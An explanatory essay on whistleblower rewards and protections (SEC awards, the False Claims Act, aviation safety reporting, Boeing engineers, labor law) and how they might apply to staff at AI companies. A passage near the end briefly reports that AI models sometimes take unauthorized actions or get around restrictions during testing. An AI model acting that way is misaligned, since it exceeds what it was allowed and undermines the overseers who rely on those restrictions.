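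The SEC divides a shared award according to how important each person's information was and how much they helped investigators. Taking part in the misconduct or delaying a report without good reason reduces an award. If 30% of the money a case brings in is no more than $5 million, the SEC normally pays the full 30%, as eCFR's *§ 240.21F-6 Criteria for determining amount of award* explains. Three informants in a case that brought in $10 million would usually share $3 million.

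Reporting early can bring a much larger reward. In 2024, two people received about $98 million in one case. The person whose tip started the investigation got $82 million, and the person who helped later got $16 million.

The three could avoid competing by submitting one joint tip. The SEC usually treats joint whistleblowers as a single claimant and pays them equal shares unless they ask for a different division. The SEC reported that in fiscal year 2025 one group shared more than $4.5 million for exposing their employer's false statements about an investment project, and that another group shared about $12 million.

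A bigger group doesn't get a bigger award, so each new member has to improve the chance of winning. If two people have a 20% chance of sharing $7.2 million, each can expect $720,000 on average. Adding a third reduces each share from $3.6 million to $2.4 million, so the original two gain only if the chance rises above 30%. A colleague with access to different evidence could easily raise the chance that much, but one who has only heard the story secondhand probably won't. The SEC can also increase the award of someone who encourages others to help investigators.

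### The race to file under the False Claims Act

The False Claims Act lets a private person sue on the government's behalf when a company has defrauded it. An AI company could face such a suit if it lied about a model's safety tests to win a Pentagon contract. The company may have to pay three times the government's loss, plus penalties. The whistleblower usually receives 15% to 25% of the money recovered if the government takes over the case, and 25% to 30% if it doesn't.

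This law is much harsher on people who file second. Under its **first-to-file rule**, while one person's suit is pending, only the government can bring a related suit based on the same underlying facts. If the analyst files on Monday and the engineer files the same allegations on Friday, a court will normally dismiss the engineer's suit. On a $30 million recovery, the analyst could receive $7.5 million and the engineer nothing.

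The rule encourages people to report quickly, but it also gives them a reason to hide their plans from colleagues. An engineer who asks a coworker to confirm a suspicion may end up competing with that coworker for the reward.

Whistleblowers can file one suit together, or they can sign a **sharing agreement**, a contract to divide any award no matter who files first. Three employees might agree to split it 50%, 30% and 20%. Such agreements are also useful after several people have filed separately, since arguing over which suit came first could take years and cost everyone money. A good agreement covers how they will share expenses, who can accept a settlement offer, and what happens if a court dismisses one of them from the case. The company's lawyers may ask about the agreement at trial, so no one's share should ever depend on their testimony.

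A False Claims Act suit begins under seal and stays secret while the government investigates. The seal lasts at least 60 days, and courts often extend it for years. The whistleblowers can't tell the public about the suit during that time, so it is a poor way to stop a model due for release next week.

### Harry Markopolos's team

Rewards and teamwork don't help if the agency ignores the tip. In 1999 Harry Markopolos worked at an investment firm in Boston, where a colleague, Frank Casey, told him about the remarkably steady returns of the New York financier Bernard Madoff. The firm wanted Markopolos to design a competing product. He concluded that Madoff's stated strategy could not produce such returns and Madoff was probably running a Ponzi scheme, which pays existing investors with money from new ones.

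Casey and another colleague, Neil Chelo, helped Markopolos gather evidence. Michael Ocrant, a financial journalist, joined them and interviewed Madoff for a skeptical article in 2001. Markopolos sent the SEC several reports between 2000 and 2008. The best known, *The World's Largest Hedge Fund is a Fraud* (2005), listed about thirty warning signs.

The SEC opened an investigation after the 2005 report and closed it without finding the fraud. Madoff was arrested only in December 2008, after he confessed to his sons and they told the authorities. His clients' statements then showed about $65 billion, most of which had never existed.

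The four people on Markopolos's team had different skills and reached the correct answer after years of work, but none of them worked for Madoff, so they had to infer the fraud from marketing material, market data and conversations with investors. The SEC's inspector general later found that investigators had discounted Markopolos partly because he was neither an employee nor an investor. The investigators also never checked Madoff's supposed trades with an independent source, which could have exposed him quickly. Adding more outsiders to the team would not have solved these problems, but an employee with access to the trading records might have.

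Money was not the team's main reason to persist, at least by 2005. The SEC could then pay rewards only for insider trading cases, and Markopolos noted in his report that he would get nothing if Madoff was running a Ponzi scheme. The scandal helped persuade Congress to create today's much broader reward program in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010.

### Contracts that impede a report

Employees don't need to be released from a confidentiality agreement to talk to the SEC about a possible securities violation. Rule 21F-17 forbids anyone to impede these conversations, including by "enforcing, or threatening to enforce, a confidentiality agreement", according to eCFR's *§ 240.21F-17 Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations*. The rule excepts some information covered by legal privilege. In 1994, by contrast, Henry Waxman's subcommittee had to ask Philip Morris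 to release two scientists from their confidentiality agreements.

The SEC can punish a company for the wording of its contracts even if the company never enforced them. Many of the agency's cases involved only the possibility that the wording would deter someone, according to Troutman Pepper Locke (2025). The rule is therefore more useful than a defense in court, because it can remove a clause before anyone risks breaching it.

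In May 2026 the retailer Foot Locker agreed to pay $148,000 over severance agreements signed by about 148 departing employees, according to *SEC Enforcement* (2026). The agreements made them give up any SEC whistleblower award, as Regulatory Oversight explains. It was the first case of this kind under the SEC's current chair, Paul Atkins, so the agency has not abandoned its rule against such terms. But a penalty of about $1,000 per agreement will do little to deter a large company.

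Some earlier penalties were much larger. According to the SEC's *J.P. Morgan to Pay $18 Million for Violating Whistleblower Protection Rule* (2024), a J.P. Morgan company paid $18 million for having hundreds of clients sign confidential agreements when it gave them credits or settlements of more than $1,000. In the same month of 2023, the investment firm D. E. Shaw paid $10 million over employee agreements, and Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, paid $225,000 for making departing staff waive whistleblower awards.

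The Monolith case matters for privately held AI companies because it shows that the SEC applies the rule to private companies too. A lawyer writing in the National Law Review has questioned whether the agency's authority extends to every "person", as the rule's wording suggests. Companies have usually settled instead of testing this in court.

### The 2024 complaint about OpenAI

OpenAI was also a private company when whistleblowers complained about it to the SEC. In July 2024, after the dispute over its exit agreements, *The Washington Post* reported on their letter to the agency's chair. The whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI's agreements required staff to waive their right to whistleblower awards and to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities. Their lawyers argued that this violated Rule 21F-17, and asked the SEC to make OpenAI produce its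 agreements and to fine it for each improper agreement.

According to AIWI, nobody has publicly disclosed whether the SEC took any direct action. The agency usually keeps investigations confidential and can close them without an announcement, so the lack of an announcement doesn't show whether it investigated. In August 2024, Senator Chuck Grassley asked Sam Altman about possible SEC investigations and how many employees had requested permission to disclose information to federal authorities. The answer to the second question might have shown whether the consent requirement had been used.

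Even a successful complaint might have earned the whistleblowers nothing. If 500 people signed the agreements and OpenAI paid Foot Locker's rate of $1,000 per person, the penalty would be $500,000, below the $1 million threshold for an award. An $18 million penalty like J.P. Morgan's would have produced an award of $1.8 million to $5.4 million. But the people who complained mainly wanted to change the contracts, and OpenAI had already agreed to change some of them under pressure from the press.

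### Protection from retaliation, and Anthropic's listing

Rule 21F-17 restricts what a company can put in a contract. Two other laws let an employee sue over retaliation, and they cover different people.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 covers employees of companies with publicly traded shares, and employees of many of those companies' subsidiaries and contractors. It protects employees who reasonably believe the company is committing certain kinds of fraud or breaking an SEC rule and report it to a manager, a federal agency or Congress.

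The Dodd-Frank Act also covers private companies, but it protects employees from retaliation only if they have already reported to the SEC. The Supreme Court confirmed this requirement in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), a case brought by an executive who had complained only inside the company before it fired him. An employee of a private AI company who suspects securities fraud is therefore better protected by writing to the SEC before telling a manager, or at the same time.

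| | Sarbanes-Oxley | Dodd-Frank |
|---|---|---|
| Private companies | Mostly not covered | Covered |
| Report only to a manager | Protected | Not protected |
| Back pay | Full amount | Double |
| Deadline | 180 days, to OSHA | Usually six years, in court |
| Can an arbitration clause apply? | No | Often |

Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026, as the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*. Sarbanes-Oxley now protects its staff, as it already protected staff at Google and Meta. An Anthropic researcher who tells a manager that the company is misleading shareholders about its safety tests no longer has to contact the SEC to be protected. The company also cannot send any resulting retaliation claim to private arbitration.

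The listing also gives staff more statements to check, because a public company must publish regular reports and describe the main risks to its business, and executives must certify the reports. An engineer who finds that a report misdescribes a test can point to a specific false statement. But if the company describes the danger honestly and releases the model anyway, there may be no fraud to report. Both laws generally protect only people who work in the United States, so they may not help a researcher in London.

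Staff may gain more from being able to sell their shares. Once any post-listing restrictions end, Anthropic's staff can sell vested shares on the open market without waiting for the company to organize a sale. Half of the engineer's expected cost came from equity, so being able to sell could lower that cost considerably, though only for vested shares.

An employee who sells shares because of an alarming test result that isn't public may be committing insider trading. The employee should talk to a lawyer before selling any shares, since a suspicious sale could ruin both the employee and the credibility of the report.

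### Evidence on rewards and retaliation

The best-known study of who exposes corporate fraud is *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), by the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales. They examined 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. They started from shareholder lawsuits, removed those that looked frivolous, and traced who had exposed each fraud. Employees exposed 17% of the cases, more than auditors (10%) or the SEC (7%).

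Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare, compared with 14% in other industries. Healthcare companies often bill the government, so their employees can earn rewards under the False Claims Act. Dyck and colleagues found no sign that these rewards had led to more frivolous suits. The comparison supports rewards, but healthcare cases made up only about a tenth of the sample, and the industry differs from others in many ways.

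In the same study, 82% of named employees said they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had seen their duties change significantly. This can't be the rate for all whistleblowers, because it leaves out people who stayed anonymous and those whose employers quietly fixed the problem. Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos found a lower rate, more than a third, among people who had sued under the False Claims Act, but that rate includes only firings, so the two figures are less inconsistent than they look.

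In *Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions* (2018), Andrew Call and three colleagues compared 658 US enforcement actions from 1978 to 2012, using government records to identify those with a whistleblower. After adjusting for other differences, they found that whistleblower involvement was associated with about $93 million more in penalties against the company, $57 million more in penalties against its employees and 27 more months in prison for executives. Regulators also began proceedings sooner when a whistleblower was involved.

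These large differences may overstate how much whistleblowers help. Whistleblowers may be more likely to come forward about the worst frauds, or regulators may take up a tip only when the evidence is already strong. Adjusting for the size of a fraud helps, but researchers can't measure everything that makes a case serious.

Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos tested cash rewards more directly in *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (2021). They studied several thousand False Claims Act suits, using differences in how federal appeals courts treated whistleblowers, which made suing more rewarding in some parts of the country. Stronger incentives led to more suits and longer government investigations. The government also joined a larger share of the suits, and a larger share settled. Those shares should have fallen if money had mostly attracted people with bad claims.

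This is the strongest of the three pieces of evidence that rewards work, because employees have little influence over how the local appeals court rules. It is consistent with the research on unemployment benefits, in which people reported more when losing their job cost them less. But all of this evidence concerns misconduct that somebody eventually exposed, usually with a clear violation and a sum of money at stake. An AI researcher worried about a dangerous but legal model is in a different position, and no study has tested whether a reward would change what they do.

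### Dangers that produce no fine

A percentage reward gives the engineer nothing if the warning works. Suppose a regulator hears about the bioweapon results and persuades the company to delay the model. The company pays no fine, so the engineer's 30% of the proceeds is zero, and the engineer would have earned more by waiting for a disaster.

Rewards can work for safety when the law punishes companies for hiding a danger. Kim Gwang-ho, an engineer at Hyundai, told US regulators in 2016 about engine defects that the company had been slow to deal with, and Hyundai fired him. In 2021 the US road safety agency awarded him more than $24 million, or 30% of the penalties it had collected from Hyundai and its affiliate Kia. But like the SEC's program, the auto-safety program limits awards to 10% to 30% of the money collected, according to the rule as published by CustomsMobile.

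Copying that formula into SB 53, California's AI law, would achieve little because the law caps penalties at $1 million per violation. A 30% award would be at most $300,000, well below the engineer's expected cost of $720,000. The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover for developers of general-purpose models. Such fines could support very large awards, but the Act offers none. The federal AI whistleblower bill offers compensation for retaliation but no reward.

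A fixed prize would avoid the problem. The government could charge large developers a fee and use the money to pay for confirmed warnings, whether or not anyone was fined. To cover the engineer's expected cost, the prize has to be at least:

*expected cost ÷ chance of receiving the prize*

With a 30% chance of winning, that comes to $2.4 million. At one in seven, the rate for people whose SEC claims reached a final decision, it is about $5 million. Even these amounts may be too low, because the costs come first and the prize comes years later, if at all. Paying part of the prize as soon as officials confirm the main facts would help with rent and legal fees.

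Somebody would still have to decide what counts as a confirmed warning. AI experts often disagree about whether a model is dangerous, and if no disaster happens, nobody can tell whether one would have happened without the warning. It would be easier to pay for facts that officials can check, such as a failed test that the company concealed from its own safety board. This would leave out some important warnings, especially those based on a researcher's judgment instead of a test result.

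One objection to large prizes is that they would attract false tips. The SEC's two prolific correspondents show that a program can attract a lot of useless mail. But the research on the False Claims Act is reassuring, and anyone seeking an SEC award must declare under penalty of perjury that their tip is true to the best of their knowledge. The SEC can also permanently bar people who repeatedly make frivolous claims for awards, as it did to five people in fiscal year 2025. The greater risk for AI is probably an honest but mistaken tip that delays a harmless model. Paying only after experts have examined the evidence would protect the prize money, but it would not prevent the delay.

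Critics also worry that rewards discourage employees from telling their managers, who could fix a problem fastest. The SEC tries to prevent this by increasing awards for people who report internally. If they then go to the SEC within 120 days, it treats their tip as if it had arrived on the date of the internal report. In earlier annual reports, the agency said that roughly three-quarters or more of the insiders who won awards had first raised their concerns internally or knew that a supervisor was already aware of them. This figure is encouraging, but it covers only award winners, who had a financial reason to report internally.

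The more serious objection is that rewards can encourage delay. If the award is a share of the fine, an employee may gain by letting the fraud grow. The SEC reduced eight awards for unreasonable delay in fiscal year 2025, and the first-to-file rule penalizes waiting even more severely. Neither deterrent works well when only one person knows about a danger, because that person has no rival and can invent a reason for waiting. A prize for AI warnings could instead fall sharply once the model is released. An engineer would then earn the most by reporting before release, while officials can still act.

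## Reporting without penalty in aerospace

A prize compensates engineers for losses they suffer after giving a warning. Aviation regulators have tried to prevent some of those losses by promising not to punish people who report certain mistakes. NASA's contractors had no such arrangement in 1986, when several engineers tried to stop the launch of the space shuttle *Challenger*.

### The engineers at Morton Thiokol

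Morton Thiokol, an aerospace company in Utah, made the space shuttle's booster rockets. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between the rockets' segments, but on some flights hot gas had burned past a seal. Six months before the Challenger launch, Roger Boisjoly, an engineer on the task force studying the problem, warned in a memo of "a catastrophe of the highest order — loss of human life" (Michigan Public, 2026).

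Forecasters expected freezing weather before the launch on 28 January. Cold rubber is less flexible, so the engineers feared the O-rings would not seal in time. Boisjoly and four colleagues argued against the launch late into the previous night, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Roger Boisjoly dies at 73; engineer tried to halt Challenger launch* (2012).

Thiokol's managers at first advised NASA to delay the launch of *Challenger*. After NASA officials challenged that advice, the managers talked privately, and one told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then approved the launch. Allan McDonald, the company's senior representative at the launch site, refused to sign the approval, so a vice president in Utah signed it. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, and all seven astronauts died.

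The engineers had spoken up together, but only the managers had a vote, and the NASA officials who made the final decision did not know about the dispute. A channel to someone outside that chain of command would probably have helped more than support from another five engineers.

Company lawyers advised the engineers to answer a presidential commission's questions with yes or no and volunteer nothing. Boisjoly, McDonald and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, ignored the advice. Boisjoly and McDonald also gave the commission internal documents. Thiokol then demoted McDonald and put Boisjoly on leave, according to The Salt Lake Tribune (2021). A company executive denied that these moves were punishment, but two senators who heard his explanation still had reservations, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Thiokol Aide Denies Pair Were Punished*.

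Congress could threaten Thiokol's income because NASA was a major customer. Representative Edward Markey introduced a joint resolution to bar the company from future NASA contracts over its treatment of McDonald and any other engineers who had spoken freely. KPBS (2021) reports that the company backed down. It made McDonald a vice president and put him in charge of redesigning the joints, which worked when shuttle flights resumed in 1988. He stayed at Thiokol until 2001.

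Boisjoly fared much worse, although Markey's threat covered him too. Colleagues and neighbors shunned him, and managers kept him away from space work. He took disability leave after six months with a diagnosis of post-traumatic stress disorder, according to Whistleblowing Today. KERA News reports that his lawsuits against Thiokol and NASA failed. A court dismissed one of them, a False Claims Act suit, partly because NASA had known about the engineers' objections.

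Markey could press Thiokol to restore McDonald's career, much as Mississippi could make a tobacco company drop its suit against Jeffrey Wigand. Neither could make colleagues forgive an insider. McDonald was also useful to Thiokol, which needed a redesign that NASA would trust. A whistleblower whose employer doesn't need their help in this way can't count on the same treatment.

### A report to NASA

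In December 1974 a TWA jet hit a Virginia mountain after its crew misunderstood an approach instruction, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same mistake. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, started a program to collect safety warnings in 1975. Pilots had reason not to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licenses, so the FAA asked NASA to act as a third party, according to AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) began in 1976 and is open to pilots, air traffic controllers, flight attendants, mechanics and ground staff.

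Suppose a pilot misreads an instruction and climbs 500 feet above the assigned altitude. No other aircraft is nearby, and nobody is hurt. The pilot sends NASA a form describing what happened, with their name and contact details on a separate strip. An analyst, often a retired pilot or controller, reads it and may call the pilot with questions. NASA then date-stamps the strip and returns it as proof that the pilot filed the report. It also removes other details that could identify the pilot.

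If the hazard needs quick attention, NASA sends an alert to someone who can correct it. Other reports may go into a public database, research studies or a newsletter called *CALLBACK*, according to NASA's *program briefing*. Other crews can then learn that the instruction is easy to misread, but not who misread it.

The FAA might still discover the error from radar. It could then find that the pilot had broken a rule, but it would not impose a fine or suspend the license if the pilot met four conditions, which NASA sets out in a briefing:

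1. the violation was inadvertent;
2. it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence;
3. the FAA had not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years;
4. the pilot sent the report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they should have become aware of it.

The FAA also can't use the report itself as evidence, unless it concerns a crime or an accident. NASA passes those reports to the authorities with the reporter's name still attached.

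The waiver binds only the FAA, so an airline that learns of the error some other way can still discipline the pilot. It also doesn't cover anyone who broke a rule on purpose, even under pressure from a manager.

According to NASA, ASRS had received more than 1,485,000 reports and issued over 6,350 alerts by September 2017, or about one alert for every 230 reports. Nearly 8,000 reports were arriving each month. An older InvestigateWest article reported that about ten part-time experts read every report within three days but fully processed only 20%. Funding had been flat since 1997.

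### A report to a joint committee

An **Aviation Safety Action Program** (ASAP) also protects employees from their employer. The company, the FAA and usually a union sign an agreement, and each appoints a member to an event review committee. The committee reads every report and tries to reach a consensus on what to do.

The pilot who climbed too high would report to the airline's program, traditionally within about a day. According to the FAA's *AC 120-66B* (2002), if the committee accepts the report, the FAA takes no legal enforcement action based on it, and the airline does not use it to discipline the pilot. The committee might ask the pilot to take extra training or the airline to rewrite a confusing procedure. Its members usually know who sent the report, so the pilot relies on the promise of no penalty rather than on anonymity.

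The committee rejects reports that involve crime, drugs, alcohol, deliberate falsification or intentional disregard for safety. The FAA's *AC 120-66C* (2020) lets it decide whether to accept a late report. That discretion makes sense, because refusing a late report about an error nobody else noticed would teach pilots to keep quiet.

NASA also receives ASAP reports, according to its 2021 presentation on applying the ASRS model to other fields, so a lesson from one airline can reach others.

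| | ASRS | ASAP |
|---|---|---|
| Who reviews the report | NASA | Company, FAA and usually a union |
| Who can learn the reporter's name | NASA, until it returns the strip | Usually the committee |
| Deadline | 10 days, for the waiver | Often about a day, with discretion |
| Protection from the FAA | No fine or suspension | No legal enforcement action |
| Protection from the employer | None | No discipline based on an accepted report |
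| Deliberate violations | Not protected | Not protected |

### Do the programs make flying safer?

The number of reports shows that people will describe their own mistakes when they trust the recipient, but it is much weaker evidence about safety. Commercial flying has become far safer since the 1970s, but aircraft, training and collision-warning systems improved over the same period. Researchers also cannot measure danger by counting ASRS reports, because people choose whether to send them. The reference article *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* warns against treating the reports as a statistically valid dataset.

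Research on ASAP has mostly examined how its event review committees work. According to the FAA's *Best Practices for Event Review Committees*, a study that Sandia Laboratories published in 2000 looked at how the committees reach decisions, at a time when the program covered only one airline's pilots. The American Institutes for Research's *Best Practices for Airline Safety Event Review Committees* describes a later 12-month project to identify good practice. Neither project compared accident rates at similar airlines with and without a program, which would have been much more informative.

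Some evidence comes from railroads, for which NASA has run a similar confidential program. A federal evaluation found that derailments fell at one pilot site after the program began. The drop at a single site could have other explanations, but an effect from the program is plausible because many near misses are known only to the person involved.

An ASAP also lasts only as long as its members agree to continue it. In 2008 the program for American Airlines pilots lapsed after the company and the union disagreed about discipline. Every pilot lost the program's protection, including those who had no part in the dispute.

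### Boeing's engineers

The FAA authorizes some Boeing employees to certify the company's work on the agency's behalf, although Boeing pays them. After two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, Congress ordered an expert panel to review this arrangement and the company's safety culture. The panel conducted more than 250 interviews for its report, which the FAA published in February 2024. Seven weeks earlier, a plug filling an unused doorway had blown out of a 737 in flight.

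Koenig (2024) reported that the experts found a "disconnect" between senior managers and workers, as well as employees who questioned whether they could raise problems without retaliation. Constantly changing safety procedures had also confused people, and a promise of protection is of little use to employees who don't know which channel to use.

Boeing had reorganized to make it harder for managers to interfere with the staff who work for the FAA. But managers could still retaliate through pay and furlough rankings, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes* (2024). Such retaliation is hard to prove, because a smaller raise can look like an ordinary performance judgment. The FAA agreed with all 53 of the panel's recommendations, 44 of which were for Boeing alone, according to the FAA's *Review Panel’s Final Report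 on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024).

The Society of Professional Engineering Employees in Aerospace (SPEEA), the union for many Boeing engineers, brought a case involving two engineers who worked on the FAA's behalf. In 2022 they insisted that Boeing redo some calculations for the 777 and 787. Managers objected to the cost and delay, but the FAA backed the engineers. Both then received poor performance reviews. One left, and the other complained through Speak Up, Boeing's internal reporting system. Boeing closed the complaint, telling the engineer that it did not meet "the legal definition of retaliation", according to The Columbian.

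Boeing also had to send the FAA a report on the incident. When the company would not share it, the union complained to the National Labor Relations Board in April 2024 (SPEEA, 2024). Boeing said its investigators had found no retaliation. The board does not appear to have ruled publicly, and a ruling on access to the report would not have settled whether Boeing retaliated. The engineer had to contest the review even with the regulator's support on the technical question.

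Boeing's own figures suggest that more people now report. Submissions to Speak Up in the first two months of 2024 were up more than 500% from the same period in 2023, according to Boeing's *Chief Aerospace Safety Officer Report* (2024). The next year's edition (Boeing, 2025) shows a 220% increase in yearly volume. Greater trust may explain some of this, but the door blowout had also drawn employees' attention to safety, and Boeing was urging them to report.

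### The union's agreement with Boeing

On 31 January 2024 the union SPEEA proposed an Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP) with Boeing and the FAA to protect engineers, pilots and technical staff. According to a SPEEA memo (2024), Boeing's counterproposal would have severely restricted the program and limited oversight by the union and the FAA.

The two sides returned to the idea in their 2026 contract talks. Boeing's August offer included a letter committing the company and the union to setting up a joint review committee by 30 June 2027. SPEEA's *2026 Prof and Tech Contract Summary* (2026) describes the committee as "similar to" an ASAP and as a way to raise safety issues without fear of reprisal. The letter, in the draft contract Boeing published, is much vaguer. It does not mention discipline, set a deadline for reports or explain what happens when the two sides disagree.

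Members rejected the August offer but ratified a revised one with immediate 10% raises on 1 October, according to KIRO 7's *SPEEA members approve Boeing contracts with 10% raises after rejecting earlier offer* (2026). The contracts cover 17,000 people. Boeing's highlights of the revised offer mention pay and remote work, so the revised contracts probably keep the committee.

The FAA has no seat on the planned committee. Its power to waive penalties matters less here than it does for pilots, because Boeing's engineers mostly fear their managers. The committee loses more by not having an outsider who could break a deadlock, or who would at least know if the company ignored a warning.

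The August offer also settled a dispute over indemnity by protecting employees from legal action over what they do in good faith on the company's behalf. That would help an engineer sued over a certification decision, but probably not one who gave documents to Congress, since Boeing would be unlikely to agree that the engineer did so on its behalf.

### The insiders who went to Congress

Several Boeing insiders took their concerns outside the company. Ed Pierson, a former senior manager at the 737 factory, told a House committee in 2019 that he had warned executives about production problems before the first MAX crash. In April 2024 he testified to a Senate subcommittee alongside Sam Salehpour, a Boeing quality engineer. Salehpour alleged that the company had taken shortcuts in joining sections of the 787's fuselage, and that managers had threatened him and moved him to another program. Boeing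 defended the aircraft's safety and said it prohibited retaliation. Two months later the subcommittee published claims by another employee, Sam Mohawk, that the 737 factory had lost track of faulty parts.

As in the tobacco cases, officials did much of the coordinating. The insiders had seen different parts of the company, so they were better able to support a general complaint about its culture than to confirm one another's technical claims. Congress could give them an audience but could not protect them from their managers' daily decisions.

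A retaliation case can take too long to save the employee's career. John Barnett, a former quality manager at Boeing's South Carolina factory, had been pursuing one for seven years when he died by suicide in March 2024, during a week of depositions. Boeing settled a lawsuit with his family in 2025.

By late 2026, regulators had acted on some of the problems. Ryan (2026) reported in *Boeing’s $3.1 Million FAA Fine Payment Went Undisclosed* that Boeing had paid the fine over 737 production and safety violations. When the FAA proposed the fine in 2025, it alleged that a Boeing employee had pressured someone who certifies aircraft on the agency's behalf to approve a 737 that did not meet standards. Punishing such pressure is useful, but the amount is trivial for Boeing. In November, the Transportation Department's inspector general was reviewing how well the FAA oversees the company, according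 to the German article *US-Verkehrsministerium lässt FAA-Aufsicht über Boeing untersuchen*.

Accusations have continued. A former manager at Wisk Aero, a Boeing subsidiary developing self-flying air taxis, alleges that the company cut FAA-required software testing to meet a deadline and fired the manager for reporting it internally (Popa, 2026, *Boeing's autonomous air taxi subsidiary faces a whistleblower lawsuit*). Boeing's safety chief, Don Ruhmann, said in November that employees who raise concerns must feel heard, respected and above all protected (*Boeing-Sicherheitschef will Beschäftigte beim Melden von Bedenken schützen*). The planned committee will be a good test of Boeing's commitment to this.

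### Could AI companies copy this?

The aviation programs depend on a regulator that can waive penalties, a third party that people trust, and frequent small incidents to learn from. AI companies have plenty of incidents but largely lack such a regulator or a trusted third party.

AI engineers don't need a license, so no regulator can promise not to suspend one. They fear losing their jobs and shares or being sued over an NDA, and only the employer can promise not to impose those penalties. An ASAP is therefore a better model for them than ASRS. A regulator could still help by offering companies lower fines if they sign such an agreement. California could make that offer because it can fine developers under SB 53 and already receives their reports of critical safety incidents, though the legislature might have to authorize it.

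No outside body in AI has the role that NASA has in aviation. NASA understood aviation and had no power to punish pilots, which made it easier to trust. The closest US equivalent is probably the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency that studies AI systems but does not regulate them. METR also has the technical skill, but Daniel Kokotajlo's complaint about its six days at OpenAI shows how far an outside evaluator may depend on a company's permission. Either would need a standing agreement that lets staff send it confidential details without breaching their NDAs.

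Small incidents are the easiest to report without penalty. Models sometimes take unauthorized actions or get around a restriction during a test, often without serious harm. If employees of several companies reported these events to one place, analysts might notice the same monitoring failure recurring. Companies would have little reason to punish the reporters, because most of the mistakes would be honest.

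Removing names would protect AI staff less than it protects pilots, because so few people see any one test. An organization handling AI reports as NASA handles aviation reports would have to combine similar incidents or delay publication, and some reports would still be too distinctive to publish.

The engineer with the bioweapon results has a harder problem, because the manager has knowingly decided to release the model. ASRS would offer nothing to the engineer, who has broken no rule. A committee like an ASAP's could show the results to a regulator, but the company's representative would probably learn who had sent them. In the invented example, the agreement would have to reduce the engineer's likely losses by more than 40% to make up for the certainty of being identified.

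A promise not to fire the engineer or cancel the shares could easily remove the penalty for reporting, if a court would enforce it. The committee would also need to meet within days and have a way to delay the release. Otherwise the engineer could keep the job but fail to stop the release, as Thiokol's engineers failed to stop the Challenger launch.

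## Unions and protected group action

Boeing's engineers could bargain over a reporting committee because they have a union, but very few AI researchers have one. US labor law also protects employees who act together without a union, and a researcher fired for doing so can sometimes get the job back without paying for a lawyer.

### What Section 7 protects

Section 7 of the National Labor Relations Act gives employees the right to form unions, bargain as a group, and engage in other concerted activities for their "mutual aid or protection". **Concerted activity** means action employees take together over their working conditions. Two colleagues comparing their salaries qualify, as does one person who speaks for others or tries to persuade them to join in, but someone who complains only about their own treatment usually doesn't. The law firm Thompson Coburn (2026) lists pay, benefits, safety,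 harassment and discrimination among the subjects covered, and notes that the right extends to workplaces without a union.

Seven machinists at Washington Aluminum in Baltimore walked out because their shop was bitterly cold, and the company fired them. In 1962, the Supreme Court ruled that the law protected them even though they had no union and had made no formal demand before leaving.

The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) enforces the Act. A fired employee has six months to file a charge, which costs nothing. Staff working for the agency's general counsel investigate it and, if they think it has merit, prosecute the company before an administrative law judge. The losing side can appeal to the Board and then to a federal court. But if the general counsel declines to prosecute, the employee can't bring the case alone.

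An employee who wins gets the job back, along with lost pay minus any earnings from other work. Suppose a company fires a researcher who earns $400,000 a year and who finds an equally well-paid job after three months. The company would owe about $100,000, even if the case took four years. The Board can't impose fines or punitive damages, so firing someone with good prospects elsewhere costs a company very little.

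### Why many AI warnings fall outside it

Supervisors have no Section 7 rights. The Act defines supervisors, whatever their job title, as people who use independent judgment in tasks such as hiring, firing, disciplining, assigning or responsibly directing other employees. A research lead who decides what four colleagues work on may well be a supervisor. The directors and vice presidents who signed Google's 2026 petition against classified military work almost certainly are. The Act also excludes independent contractors and managers who set company policy.

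The protest must also concern working conditions. In *Waters of Orchard Park* (2004), two nurses called a state hotline about excessive heat in a nursing home. The Board held that Section 7 did not protect the call, because the nurses were worried about the residents and not their own working conditions. An AI researcher who warns about danger to the public is in much the same position.

Employees can lose protection by revealing confidential business data, such as test results or model weights, or by attacking the company's product. In 1949, during a contract dispute, technicians at a television station owned by Jefferson Standard Broadcasting handed out leaflets that called the station's programs second-rate but did not mention the dispute. The company fired ten technicians, and in 1953 the Supreme Court upheld the dismissals as punishment for disloyalty.

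Under the **Jefferson Standard doctrine**, public criticism of an employer is generally protected if it is clearly connected to a labor dispute and is not "so disloyal, reckless, or maliciously untrue" that it loses protection (quoted in Venable's *Will the NLRB Revisit McLaren Macomb?*, 2026). Criticism that mentions the dispute can still lose protection. Workers at a Jimmy John's franchise who wanted paid sick leave put up posters suggesting that customers might be eating sandwiches made by sick staff, and the franchise fired six of them. The Board sided with the six, but a federal appeals court ruled in *MikLin Enterprises v. NLRB* (2017) that the posters were too disloyal to be protected.

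Suppose eight AI researchers, none of them supervisors, sign a letter to a newspaper. It could contain any of these statements:

| Statement | Protected? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| "The company pays new hires more than experienced staff and should close the gap." | Yes | Pay is a working condition |
| "Managers gave three of us poor reviews for objecting to a release on safety grounds." | Probably | Reviews and discipline are working conditions |
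| "The new model could help someone make a biological weapon, so the company should not release it." | Probably not | It concerns the public and attacks the product |

The second statement could qualify even though the original objection might not have. Attaching the test results to prove that the objection was sound would be risky. The third would have a slightly better chance if the researchers also demanded that nobody be forced to work on the release, but a court could treat that demand as an afterthought.

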